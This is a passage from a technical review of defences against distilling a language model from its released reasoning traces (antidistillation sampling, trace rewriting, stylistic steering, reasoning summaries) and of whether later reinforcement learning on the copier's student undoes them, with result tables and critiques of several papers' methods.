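| Mild (teacher −30%) | 30.7 | 41.3 | 25.9 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| High (teacher −86%) | 13.1 | 34.3 | 8.1 | 31.4 | 45.3 |

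Before reinforcement learning (RL), the defended students trailed the undefended one by an average of 3.1 points at low strength, 7.3 at mild and 24.9 at high. After RL, the low- and mild-strength students finished slightly ahead of the undefended one, while the high-strength student still trailed by 6.3 points. Javaheri and colleagues concluded that RL had broken the defence at the two lower strengths, and attributed the remaining gap to a very bad teacher.

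The RL-only baseline of 40.3% weakens that conclusion, because on average it left almost nothing for a defence to protect. The mild student's recovery is also less impressive because the model with no distillation started RL lower, at 24.3%, and finished only a point behind it.

Minerva gives better evidence. The undefended student finished 2.5 points above the baseline there, and the low and mild students kept nearly all of that advantage. Each Minerva score has a standard error of only about 0.7 points from the choice of problems. The average obscures the advantage because distillation lowered the GSM8K score by 2.9 points.

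Results also vary between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for this experiment. The closest thing to a repeat is the undefended student from the group's earlier comparison, which scored 30.7% on Minerva before RL and 40.2% after. The match is inexact because the traces in this experiment came from the defence's code, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Before RL, the two undefended students differ by 2.7 points on Minerva, more than the 2.4-point gap attributed to low-strength poisoning, and the low-strength student scored higher than the earlier undefended one. The apparent damage to the low-strength student may therefore be noise, but the mild student's is too large to dismiss as noise.

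After RL, the two undefended students and those with low and mild poisoning all scored between 39.2% and 40.2% on Minerva, against 36.9% for the single RL-only run. These similar scores make it more likely that the students really benefited from the teacher, and suggest that low and mild poisoning didn't remove the benefit. The argument that the defence was broken therefore depends on a benefit of about 2.5 points on one test.

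The effect of high-strength poisoning did survive RL, leaving the student 6 points below the baseline, so a copier would do better to discard those traces. But at that strength the teacher loses 86% of its accuracy, which makes its output useless to customers as well.

### Why Qwen students may end up alike

Javaheri and colleagues noticed a similar convergence in their experiments with summarised reasoning. Qwen2.5 students reached the same results after RL whether they had first trained on full traces, reconstructed traces or no traces. The researchers suggest this may be due to a peculiarity of Qwen models under RL.

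In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL but rewarded answers at random. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only a chosen wrong answer to each question raised it by 24.1 points. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards usually barely improved the score or lowered it.

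Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards raise some attempts and lower others regardless of their mathematical content, so one would expect the changes to cancel out without some asymmetry in the updates. Clipping provides one. With a limit of 20% either way, a token with probability 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit can constrain it. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Over many random updates, this difference favours whatever the model already tends to do.

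Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python without running it. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Training could therefore improve the score without teaching the model any mathematics.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 21.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On freshly generated arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. The group also found that much of its apparent gain on MATH500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the model did far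 better without the official chat template before reinforcement learning.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models.

The newest experiments suggest that the starting model matters more. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier and a later saved version of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a second set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Some of the gains came on synthetic problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the improvement.

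The prompt also mattered. When the group replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

Mao and colleagues also found two versions that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. Under the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. A defence could likewise reduce what a student can gain from RL without lowering its score beforehand, or lower that score without reducing the gain.

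The Qwen retest rewarded correct answers, so its gains need not be spurious. The finding still makes Qwen a poor choice for this question, because a model that improves under almost any RL may reach the same score whatever text it trained on first. Applying this to the 0.5B model is an extrapolation, since Shao and colleagues tested no Qwen model below 1.5 billion parameters and found that smaller models benefited less from spurious rewards. Giving the mild student random rewards would test this directly. If it still recovered, the recovery would have little to do with learning which answers are right.

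### The Llama students fell further behind

Llama-3.2-3B makes a better test because it is among the models on which spurious rewards generally failed. Javaheri and colleagues distilled it from an RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B and used the harder question set for both distillation and RL. The teacher again lost 10% of its accuracy at the low strength and 30% at the mild strength.

| Student | GSM8K before RL | GSM8K after RL | Average before RL | Average after RL | Gap before RL | Gap after RL |
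|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 21.1 | 40.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 | – | – |
| Undefended | 30.5 | 45.7 | 18.5 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Low (teacher −10%) | 27.0 | 36.9 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Mild (teacher −30%) | 23.2 | 32.5 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

RL made the low-strength gap four times as large. The gaps grew most on GSM8K, where the low-strength gap rose from 3.5 to 8.8 points and the mild one from 7.3 to 13.2. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems, so the GSM8K gaps after RL are much larger than that source of chance would explain. On Minerva, the low-strength gap grew from 0.6 to 3.3 points, while the mild one shrank slightly, from 3.3 to 2.7.

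No runs were repeated here either, but two of the students distilled before RL come close to repeats of the undefended one. The group distilled them at $\lambda=0.01$ and $0.02$, settings too weak to have a visible effect. They averaged 18.4% and 18.7%, against 18.5% for the undefended student, so the distillation step seems fairly stable for this model. How much RL varies from run to run is unknown.

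Taken at face value, the baseline makes the defence look even better. The undefended traces raised the copier's final score from 24.3% to 27.9%, while both students trained on defended traces finished below 24.3%. A copier facing this defence would do best to train without the teacher's traces, and so would lose the 3.6-point benefit.

However, the group seems to have reused that baseline from its earlier experiment on the easier question set, since all three test scores match to the decimal. A baseline on the harder questions could be higher or lower. If RL alone does worse on them, which is plausible for a model that starts out solving so few problems, the defended students may have gained something from the teacher. The gaps between students don't depend on the baseline, because they compare students with identical further training.

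The mild student failed more often at the start, so it had fewer successes to learn from and would have learned more slowly, which would explain part of the widening. The low-strength student's result is harder to explain this way. Before RL, it matched the undefended student on MATH500 (both 12.2%) and nearly matched it on Minerva, yet after RL it was 5.0 and 3.3 points behind. Training on the poisoned text may have stopped the student from producing correct solutions that it would otherwise have found occasionally. Pass@k could show this, but the group measured it only on students trained without the defence.

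More training might still close the gap. In the group's work on summaries, a second round of distillation and RL erased a 12-point difference on GSM8K between two Llama students. Nobody has given the poisoned students a second round. For now, the better of the two tests, the one on Llama, suggests that the defence lasts, contrary to the paper's title. The group's own rule was to test either several model families or one without spurious gains, so the Llama result should count for more than the Qwen one.

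### Whether a worse teacher explains the lasting gap

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama students may have stayed behind only because their teacher was worse. If so, carefully choosing harmful tokens would add no protection, and a provider could get the same result by selling a less accurate model.

The original temperature comparison counts against this, at least before RL, because undefended teachers produced much better students than equally accurate defended ones. So does an experiment in which Javaheri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on undefended traces from two RL-trained teachers. The student scored 47.4% on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scores 74.5%, and 47.5% with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scores 48.5%. The second teacher was about a third less accurate, a bigger drop than mild poisoning caused, but its student did no worse. Text from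 a model of the student's own size may be easier to learn from, which could have made up for some of the errors.

A teacher can also get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. It can reach the right answer through muddled reasoning, and a student trained on that text learns to reason the same way. The defence is meant to make the teacher worse in this sense. A worse teacher is a convincing explanation only if ordinary degradation does the same lasting damage to the student for the same loss of teacher accuracy.

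The existing comparisons all stop before RL. A suitable experiment would take teachers that have lost 10% of their accuracy through temperature or shuffled penalties, distil a Llama student from each, and run the same RL on the students. If those students also ended more than 5 points behind, the worse-teacher explanation would hold.

The retests kept all the traces, but a copier could discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer. This filter would remove most of the lasting damage with little effort if wrong answers cause it, but it would miss any damage caused by strange reasoning that leads to right answers.

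### The cost to users

Javaheri and colleagues also argue that the defence is impractical however long its effect lasts. Their Llama student showed no damage until the teacher had lost 10% of its accuracy. They think even that loss would probably deter a provider, because customers could move to a competitor with a better model.

The 10% loss is hard to justify commercially, but the evidence that a weaker setting wouldn't work is incomplete. The group dismissed $\lambda=0.01$ and $0.02$ because the students looked unharmed straight after distillation, and never ran RL on them, even though their paper warns against judging the defence before RL. At $\lambda=0.03$ the gap grew from 1.4 to 5.6 points under RL, so a gap near zero might have grown too.

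The original experiments also found a much better trade-off, in which giving up 1 point of teacher accuracy lowered the student's by 9. The student made four passes over the data, compared with one in the retest. Its learning rate was 50 times as high, and it adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Savani's group had tuned these settings to get the most out of distillation. The original evaluation also prompted every model to finish with a boxed answer, so a student couldn't lose marks by failing to give one.

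Both groups used Llama-3.2-3B, but the original undefended student reached 65%, apparently on a corrected version of GSM8K, while the one in the retest reached 30.5%, and only 45.7% after RL. A student that learns more from the teacher's text is probably also harmed more by the defence, so the retest may understate both the value of the traces and the harm of the defence. Other tests have varied the copier's budget or, as in *The Distillation Game* (2026), let the copier give more weight to the more useful traces, but they did not add RL. It is unknown how a student as strong as the original one would fare under RL.

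The defence also takes extra computing power, because each token requires two passes through the stand-in. This roughly doubled the computation needed to generate text in the original experiments, though a smaller stand-in would add less.

The quality of the text may matter more to users than the teacher's accuracy. The examples in *Antidistillation Sampling* are less reassuring than an April 2025 talk on the method by Zico Kolter, one of its developers, who described the output as looking normal to users, with a moderate loss of quality. When the teacher's overall accuracy is 82%, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet is correct but calls her "Stingy Betty" and adds the stray word "beverage". At 70.8%, an answer about a painter's sales opens with "fiber" repeated many times and an apology that the model can only help with a kind of web request, then solves the problem correctly. At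 28.4%, most of the text is fragments in two languages.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a replacement, reports the same faults, including mixed languages and meaningless tokens in solutions whose final answer is right. Accuracy scores don't reflect these faults because they depend only on the boxed answer, so the reply about the painter gets full marks.

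## Other defences that alter the released text

Later defences aim to spoil the teacher's text for students without the stray words and lost accuracy that come with antidistillation sampling. Some change how the teacher chooses its words, while others rewrite its normal answers before release. Several appear to damage students far more than antidistillation sampling does, but every student score in this section comes from a student that had no training after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues found no earlier work that tested such a defence after RL on the student.

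### Training the teacher to write differently

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrained only the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The training has two aims. The teacher should keep predicting correct text, and its predictions should move away from those of a stand-in student:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\sum_t m_t\,D\big(p_T\,\|\,p_{\text{stand-in}}\big).$$

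$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $D$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the divergence term. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so the divergence term applies only to the reasoning. The paper's formula has a plus sign, but according to its text the method maximises the divergence. Training takes only 100 steps. The reasoning typically stays coherent but fills up with doubts and repeated checks, while in a failed case it mixes languages.

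A 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.5 points on GSM8K, while a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student lost 22.7 points and a Llama student of the same size lost 12.9. The baseline for the students' losses is unclear. The description of the method gives it as students distilled from the undefended teacher, but the results caption gives it as the unmodified pre-trained model. If the caption is right, the losses don't measure how much worse students do when distilled from the defended teacher rather than the undefended one.

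*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) retested DOGe with the same teacher and the same two students, and compared training on defended text with training on undefended text. The gap on GSM8K was only 2.4 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Llama. On MATH, the original paper had reported a loss of 20.8 points for the Llama student, but in the retest that student scored only 8.3% even without a defence. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, because the retest prompted every student to finish with a boxed answer.

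Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, found a similar weakness with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. At the highest strength before the teacher's output collapsed, a student that had to give a final answer still reached 91%. The teacher's responses degenerated into repetition, but the student learned from their early parts, which were sound.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* keeps the teacher's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, $A$, that adjusts the token scores. If $z$ is the teacher's original score vector and $h$ its internal state, the released text comes from $z+\delta A(h)$, and the provider can adjust the strength of the defence by changing $\delta$. During training, a stand-in student takes a temporary step that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's text. The add-on then moves the teacher's predictions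 towards those of this worsened student, but only among tokens to which the student gives high probability. Two other terms in the training objective keep the text close to what the teacher would normally write.

These aims can cancel each other out. Let $g_u$ be the gradient that preserves the teacher's usefulness and $g_a$ the one that harms students. The method updates the add-on with $g_u+\lambda g_a$, where

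$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\right).$$

The fraction measures how much of $g_a$ is already present in $g_u$, and $\lambda$ adds enough to bring it to at least $\kappa$. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 79–80%, students averaged 47.7% with this defence and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. Generating a batch of text took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 without a defence and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling.

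*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* also tested a copier who discards the 20% of traces that the student's base model finds most surprising. At the strongest setting, this filtering raised the student's score from 34.2% to 44.6%, so the text that caused much of the damage was easy to spot. At the weakest setting, the score rose by less than a point. Neither student received further training.

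### Hiding the probabilities as well as the text

If a provider releases token scores along with the text, a copier can train on those too. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed multiplying the scores $Z$ by a learned matrix $M$ before release. They aim to reduce the conditional mutual information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, which is the information the scores contain about the preceding text $X$ beyond what the correct next token $Y$ already provides. This is hard to compute for a language model, so they train $M$ on two substitute objectives. One raises the score of the correct token, and the other changes the direction in which a stand-in student's weights would move if the student trained on the released scores.

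They prove that

$$I(X;MZ\mid Y)\le I(X;Z\mid Y),$$

because processing the scores cannot add information about the text. The inequality does not guarantee a reduction, however. If $M$ has an inverse, anyone who learns $M$ can undo the multiplication, and the two sides are equal. Such a matrix disguises the scores without removing anything from them.

If a defence of this kind worked perfectly, the released scores would reveal only the correct token, but the copier could still distil from the text. Fang and colleagues report that the method substantially weakened students under four algorithms for distilling from scores, none of which includes a later stage of training.

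### Rewriting a finished answer

A provider can protect the teacher's accuracy by letting it finish its solution before changing the text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a 120B model rewrite each solution from a 7B teacher. They had another model propose instructions for the rewriter over five rounds, and scored each instruction by how far it lowered the accuracy of three small stand-in students. The best instruction asks for formal, esoteric and densely technical language that a non-specialist would find hard to follow.

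They also trained students on the final answers alone. The figures are GSM8K accuracies in per cent.

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

Training on the rewritten traces helped a student little more than training on bare answers. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some mistakes. But a company that owns the 120B rewriter would probably sell that model instead of the 7B teacher. When the 7B teacher rewrote its own solutions, the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2%, which is still a gap of 27.5 points.

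The group also told the teacher to use the obscure style while solving the problem, without a rewriting step. Students trained on that text scored within 3% of those trained on ordinary text. One possible reason is that a small teacher may have ignored the instruction. Another is that a model solving a problem has to write down usable working to reach the answer, while a rewriter already has the answer and can leave steps out. If so, the missing steps cause much of the harm to students, and the strange vocabulary causes less.

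In Answer-then-Edit, Li and colleagues deliberately leave out steps of the teacher's solution. A small model first reduces the solution to a list of short claims, noting which depend on which. A program then merges neighbouring claims into blocks of up to four. Finally, the teacher turns the blocks into dense, formal prose that omits the intermediate working, and the system attaches the original answer. For the soda problem from the first section, the released text might leave out the equations, state only that the two purchases jointly constrain the prices and that eliminating one unknown determines the other, and then give 90.

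On GSM8K, this lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 66.3% to 19.0% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 74.2% to 11.2%. Students trained on the bare skeletons, with no merging or rewriting, scored 44.3% and 48.3%, so cutting the detail caused a little under half of the drop. The rest can't all be attributed to difficult prose, because the last step also leaves out working. Requests took about twice as long to process with the defence as without it.

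These gaps overstate the protection. A Qwen2.5-1.5B student that scores 11% or 14% on GSM8K is probably worse than the model the copier started from, so the copier would discard the text and use RL alone. In Javaheri and colleagues' comparison, doing without the teacher lowered this model's score by only half a point.

Both rewriting methods have a drawback for customers that the teacher's accuracy doesn't measure. The answer is still right, but the provider has deliberately made the working hard to follow for anyone who wants to check it or learn from it. Automatic judges gave both kinds of rewritten text nearly the same marks as the originals, but they rated qualities such as coherence and naturalness, not whether a reader could reproduce the solution.

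### Keeping the information but changing its order

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PART, a method intended to keep the working useful to readers. PART removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it.

The case for removing self-talk rests on how strongly each token affects training. If the student gives probability $p_i$ to token $i$ and the text contains token $y$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the student's scores is

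$$1-2p_y+\sum_i p_i^2.$$

With only two possible tokens, this is 0.02 when the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 when the probability is 0.1. Students assign a low probability to self-talk, so it has a large influence on their training even though it contains little information about the problem. That influence is not necessarily helpful, though, and "Wait" may also mark where a model goes back to check its work.

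A person can follow the reordered text, just as they can read a lemma before its proof. But a model that writes in this order must reach each conclusion without the help of written steps, and a student trained on such text learns to state conclusions too early.

PART is the only method here with results for students as large as 32 billion parameters. The 32B student's average score on mathematics, code and science tests fell from 69.8% to 63.7%, and a 14B student's fell from 60.8% to 49.8%. These losses are much smaller than those from rewriting, but readers also lose less. Ding and colleagues found 91% of the original passages in the reformulated text using a loose matching rule, compared with 18% in a summary. In a small survey, most participants judged the original and reformulated versions about equally informative. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the reformulating for about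 4% more computation. The students received only supervised fine-tuning.

### Misleading styles, and a model that cleans them up

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's own defence changes the teacher's style while it writes. It uses four styles: informal jottings, a digression about something irrelevant, a wrong attempt followed by a correction, and heavy jargon. For each one, they recorded the teacher's internal activations on 200 problems, once with ordinary answers and once with answers in that style. The average difference gives a direction $\hat v$, scaled to length 1. While the teacher writes, the system replaces an activation $x$ with

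$$\tilde x = x+\alpha\|x\|\hat v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A user can't switch this off by asking for plain English, because the change happens inside the model. The style varies from one request to the next, so a copier who repeats a question won't see a consistent pattern.

On GSM8K, three of the four students lost between 9% and just over 11%, and the strongest, Qwen3-8B, lost 6–7%. With digressions alone, one student lost up to 32%. The teacher ran only 18% slower. As with the other defences, the students received no further training after supervised fine-tuning.

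The system alters only the answers to requests that a detector has flagged, so ordinary customers get normal text. When the system altered half of the training answers or fewer, students did about as well as on undefended text, so a copier who gets half of its requests past the detector has largely beaten the defence. The damage became pronounced only when the system altered 75% or more of the answers.

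Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tried to clean the text before training on it. DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that swaps words and reorders sentences, did not help the students. Ma and colleagues similarly found that a simpler paraphraser made students trained on their rewritten traces even worse. But the students learned well when a general-purpose Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rewrote the text under instructions to keep every fact and calculation, drop irrelevant remarks and use a plain tone. After this rewriting, the most disruptive styles became some of the most useful, apparently because those answers were longer and more detailed.

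The cleaning model was larger than the 12B teacher, so some of the recovery may reflect the cleaning model's mathematical ability, even though it was instructed not to recompute anything. Training a student on the cleaning model's own solutions to the same problems would show how much the teacher's text added, and so whether the copier needs the teacher.

Ma and colleagues did not test this kind of cleaner. It may work less well on their rewritten traces, because a model that isn't allowed to add steps can't restore the ones a rewriter left out.

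### Nine simple defences on one student

Providers might prefer a simpler defence. *DistillGuard* compared nine defence configurations, using Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and 10,000 questions. HumanEval+ tests programming, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. The last column shows the share of its MATH-500 accuracy that the teacher lost under each defence.

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Teacher's loss |
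|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 13% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
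| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect, and only on mathematics. Deliberately wrong answers slightly lowered the conversation score. Most of the other differences are small enough that the choice of test problems could explain them, since the standard error is about 2 points on both MATH-500 and HumanEval+.

When the reasoning was removed, the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though deleting the working from a finished solution should not change its final answer. The deletion step probably lost or garbled many answers. The student would then have trained on those damaged answers, so its low score would not be due to the missing reasoning alone.

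*DistillGuard* also reports no score for the student before distillation. The student was already a capable instruction-tuned model, so the undefended text may have taught it little for a defence to remove. The copier in these tests used every answer unchanged and did not train the student further after distillation.

Paraphrasing failed here while Ma and colleagues' rewriting worked, most likely because the instructions differed. *DistillGuard* told its paraphraser to keep the content correct and complete enough to be useful, whereas Ma and colleagues chose their instruction because it harmed student models. *DistillGuard* also used a stronger student, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Ma and colleagues' rewriting also harmed an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters.

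### How RL might treat removed and disguised working

A copier can recover working that a provider has disguised, but not working that the provider never released. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's cleaning model provides a rough test for telling these apart. If a model that is not allowed to add anything can turn the defended text back into good training text, the working was still there. By this test, stylistic corruption only disguises the working, and PART should do the same because it is designed to keep the information. Answer-then-Edit removes working. DOGe and the logit adapters probably leave most of the working in place, because the teacher still has to reason to reach the answer. Trace rewriting is harder to classify, because the rewriter is told only to use obscure language, but students trained on the rewritten text learned little more than they would have from bare answers.

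Nobody has run RL on students trained on text altered by any of these defences, so the following is a prediction. A student trained on disguised working has seen the teacher's methods along with some bad habits. RL should remove the habits that lead to wrong answers and move the student towards the score that an undefended student reaches after the same RL. If the working is missing, RL can teach the student to write out steps again, but it can't supply methods that only the teacher had, so that student should move towards the RL-only baseline instead. More supervised fine-tuning could repair either student if the copier can get good solutions from another source.

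Llama-3.2-3B would again be a better model for testing this than a small Qwen. If the prediction is right, removing the working should also lower pass@64 before RL much more than disguising it does. The results for antidistillation sampling are a reason to doubt the prediction, because its text often still contains correct working, yet the Llama students trained on it fell further behind under RL.

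## Showing summaries instead of full reasoning

Customers of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models see a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. OpenAI's developer guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models do not return the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that reasoning traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable for training another model.

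A provider might keep showing summaries even if they did nothing to stop copying. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, point out that a full trace may expose private information or a provider's safety policies. Javaheri and colleagues add that summaries reportedly keep models from revealing memorised passwords.

Javaheri and colleagues trained one student on a teacher's full reasoning and another on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. They then trained both students with the same reinforcement learning. If the second student catches up with the first, the summaries have failed as a defence.

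### What a summary leaves out

One question in the experiment asks for the remainder after dividing $f(x)=(x^4-1)(x^2-1)$ by $1+x+x^2$. The remainder must have the form $ax+b$. The teacher takes a root $\omega$ of the divisor, so that $\omega^2+\omega+1=0$ and $\omega^3=1$. The divisor is zero at $\omega$, so $f(\omega)$ equals the remainder there. Because $\omega^4=\omega$ and $\omega^2-1=-2-\omega$,

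$$f(\omega)=(\omega-1)(-2-\omega)=2-\omega-\omega^2=3.$$

The other root also gives 3. A linear expression that equals 3 at two different points equals 3 everywhere, so the remainder is 3.

The summary keeps the plan and the main results: find the roots, compute $f(\omega)=(\omega-1)(-2-\omega)$, simplify it to 3, do the same for the other root, and solve for $a$ and $b$. It leaves out why the roots determine the remainder and how the powers of $\omega$ reduce. Those steps are routine for a model that can do some algebra. The idea of substituting the roots is harder to find, and the summary states it. So a weak model may be able to write out a full solution from the summary even if it could not have solved the problem alone.

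### Full and reconstructed working from an open teacher

The group began with an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B-RL, because its full reasoning was available for comparison. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family, as a real copier's model probably would be. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the summaries, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, no larger than the student, turned them back into full solutions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The second round used harder questions.

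| Stage | Working used | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Distillation | Full | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| Distillation | Reconstructed | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| RL | Full | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 30.5 |
| RL | Reconstructed | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| Second distillation | Full | 41.2 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 25.0 |
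| Second distillation | Reconstructed | 32.3 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Second RL | Full | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| Second RL | Reconstructed | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |

After the first distillation, the student trained on reconstructed working trailed on all three tests, by 4.9 points on average. RL then reduced the gap on Minerva from 3.4 points to 1.1, and on MATH500 the student trained on reconstructed working finished 1.6 points ahead. A tester who stopped before RL would have concluded that summaries were a useful defence.

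This is better evidence than the Qwen retest of antidistillation sampling, because here the teacher's text clearly helped. Compared with RL alone, full working raised the final scores by 6.3 points on Minerva and 4.6 on MATH500, and reconstructed working raised them by 5.2 and 6.2. Still, this does not establish that the two kinds of working are equally good. The gap on Minerva was 1.1 points, but the choice of problems alone would allow a true gap of almost 3, and the group reports no repeated runs.

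On GSM8K, RL widened the gap from 9.4 points to 12.0. The student trained on reconstructed working finished 4 points below the RL-only baseline, so for grade-school problems a copier would have done better to skip distillation and train with RL alone.

### The case for leaving out GSM8K

Javaheri and colleagues base their main comparison on Minerva and MATH500. They reason that copiers mostly want help with hard problems, where the teacher is much better than the student. That is plausible, since anyone can find solutions to grade-school problems elsewhere.

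However, GSM8K is not easy for this student, which never reached 50% on it. The group also included GSM8K in the average it used to judge antidistillation sampling. On that three-test average, full working added 6.2 points over RL alone, while reconstructed working added only 2.4. By this measure, summaries would count as a partly successful defence after one round, because the copier lost about 60% of the benefit of full working.

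Neither of the group's two explanations fully accounts for the low GSM8K score. The first is that training on reconstructed working makes the student forget easier mathematics. But the student's score rose from 0.8% to 24.0% during distillation and again under RL, so it seems to have learned less than the other student rather than lost an ability. The second is that the training questions included too few easy problems. Both students trained on the same questions, so a shortage of easy ones can't explain the difference between them unless it made the reconstructed text more harmful.

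The cause may be something in how the reconstructing model writes, such as its way of doing arithmetic. If so, a student trained on that model's own solutions should also do badly on GSM8K.

### A second round moves the gap

In the second round, the student trained on reconstructed working caught up on GSM8K, scoring 49.0% against 48.4%. The average gap shrank to 1.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. The GSM8K result supports the group's view that the earlier loss there was temporary. A capable copier would probably run several rounds anyway.

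But there was now a gap of 2.6 points on Minerva and 1.8 on MATH500, the two tests that Javaheri and colleagues consider most relevant. Averaged over those two tests, the gap was 2.7 points after the first distillation, zero after the first RL and 2.2 at the end. They call the final gap small and suggest that the two kinds of working may differ in ways that one round doesn't reveal. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap on Minerva, although ordinary variation between RL runs might.

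The RL-only model did not get a second round, so we can't tell how much of the final 31.0% came from the teacher, or whether a 2-point gap is a small or large part of the teacher's contribution.

### Where the benefit comes from

The reconstructing model was already instruction-tuned, so it might have taught the student without the summaries. To check, the group had it solve the questions without summaries and trained a student on its solutions. After RL, that student did no better than the RL-only baseline on the harder problems, so the benefit depended on the summaries.

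It's less clear which part of the summaries mattered. Each summary includes the final answer, and a model that knows the answer will probably write more correct solutions than one that has to find it. A copier who runs RL already has the answers to the training questions, because the reward depends on them. Another control would give the reconstructing model the question and the known answer but no summary. If its solutions trained the student equally well, the copier would have gained nothing from the teacher.

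In another control, the group trained a student directly on the summaries. Its score rose after distillation but was level with the baseline after RL. Testing straight after distillation can therefore overstate a copier's success as well as a defender's.

A likely reason is that a student trained on summaries learns to state results without the steps it needs to reach them. If so, training on summaries should raise pass@k at high $k$ much less than training on reconstructed reasoning. Nobody has measured pass@k for these students.

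### Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with three commercial teacher models, using the answers and summaries that any customer receives. They avoided the providers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons. They obtained full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini through a security flaw that they had disclosed to the companies. Google had already fixed the flaw in its models, so they could not compare summaries with full traces for Gemini Flash 3.6.

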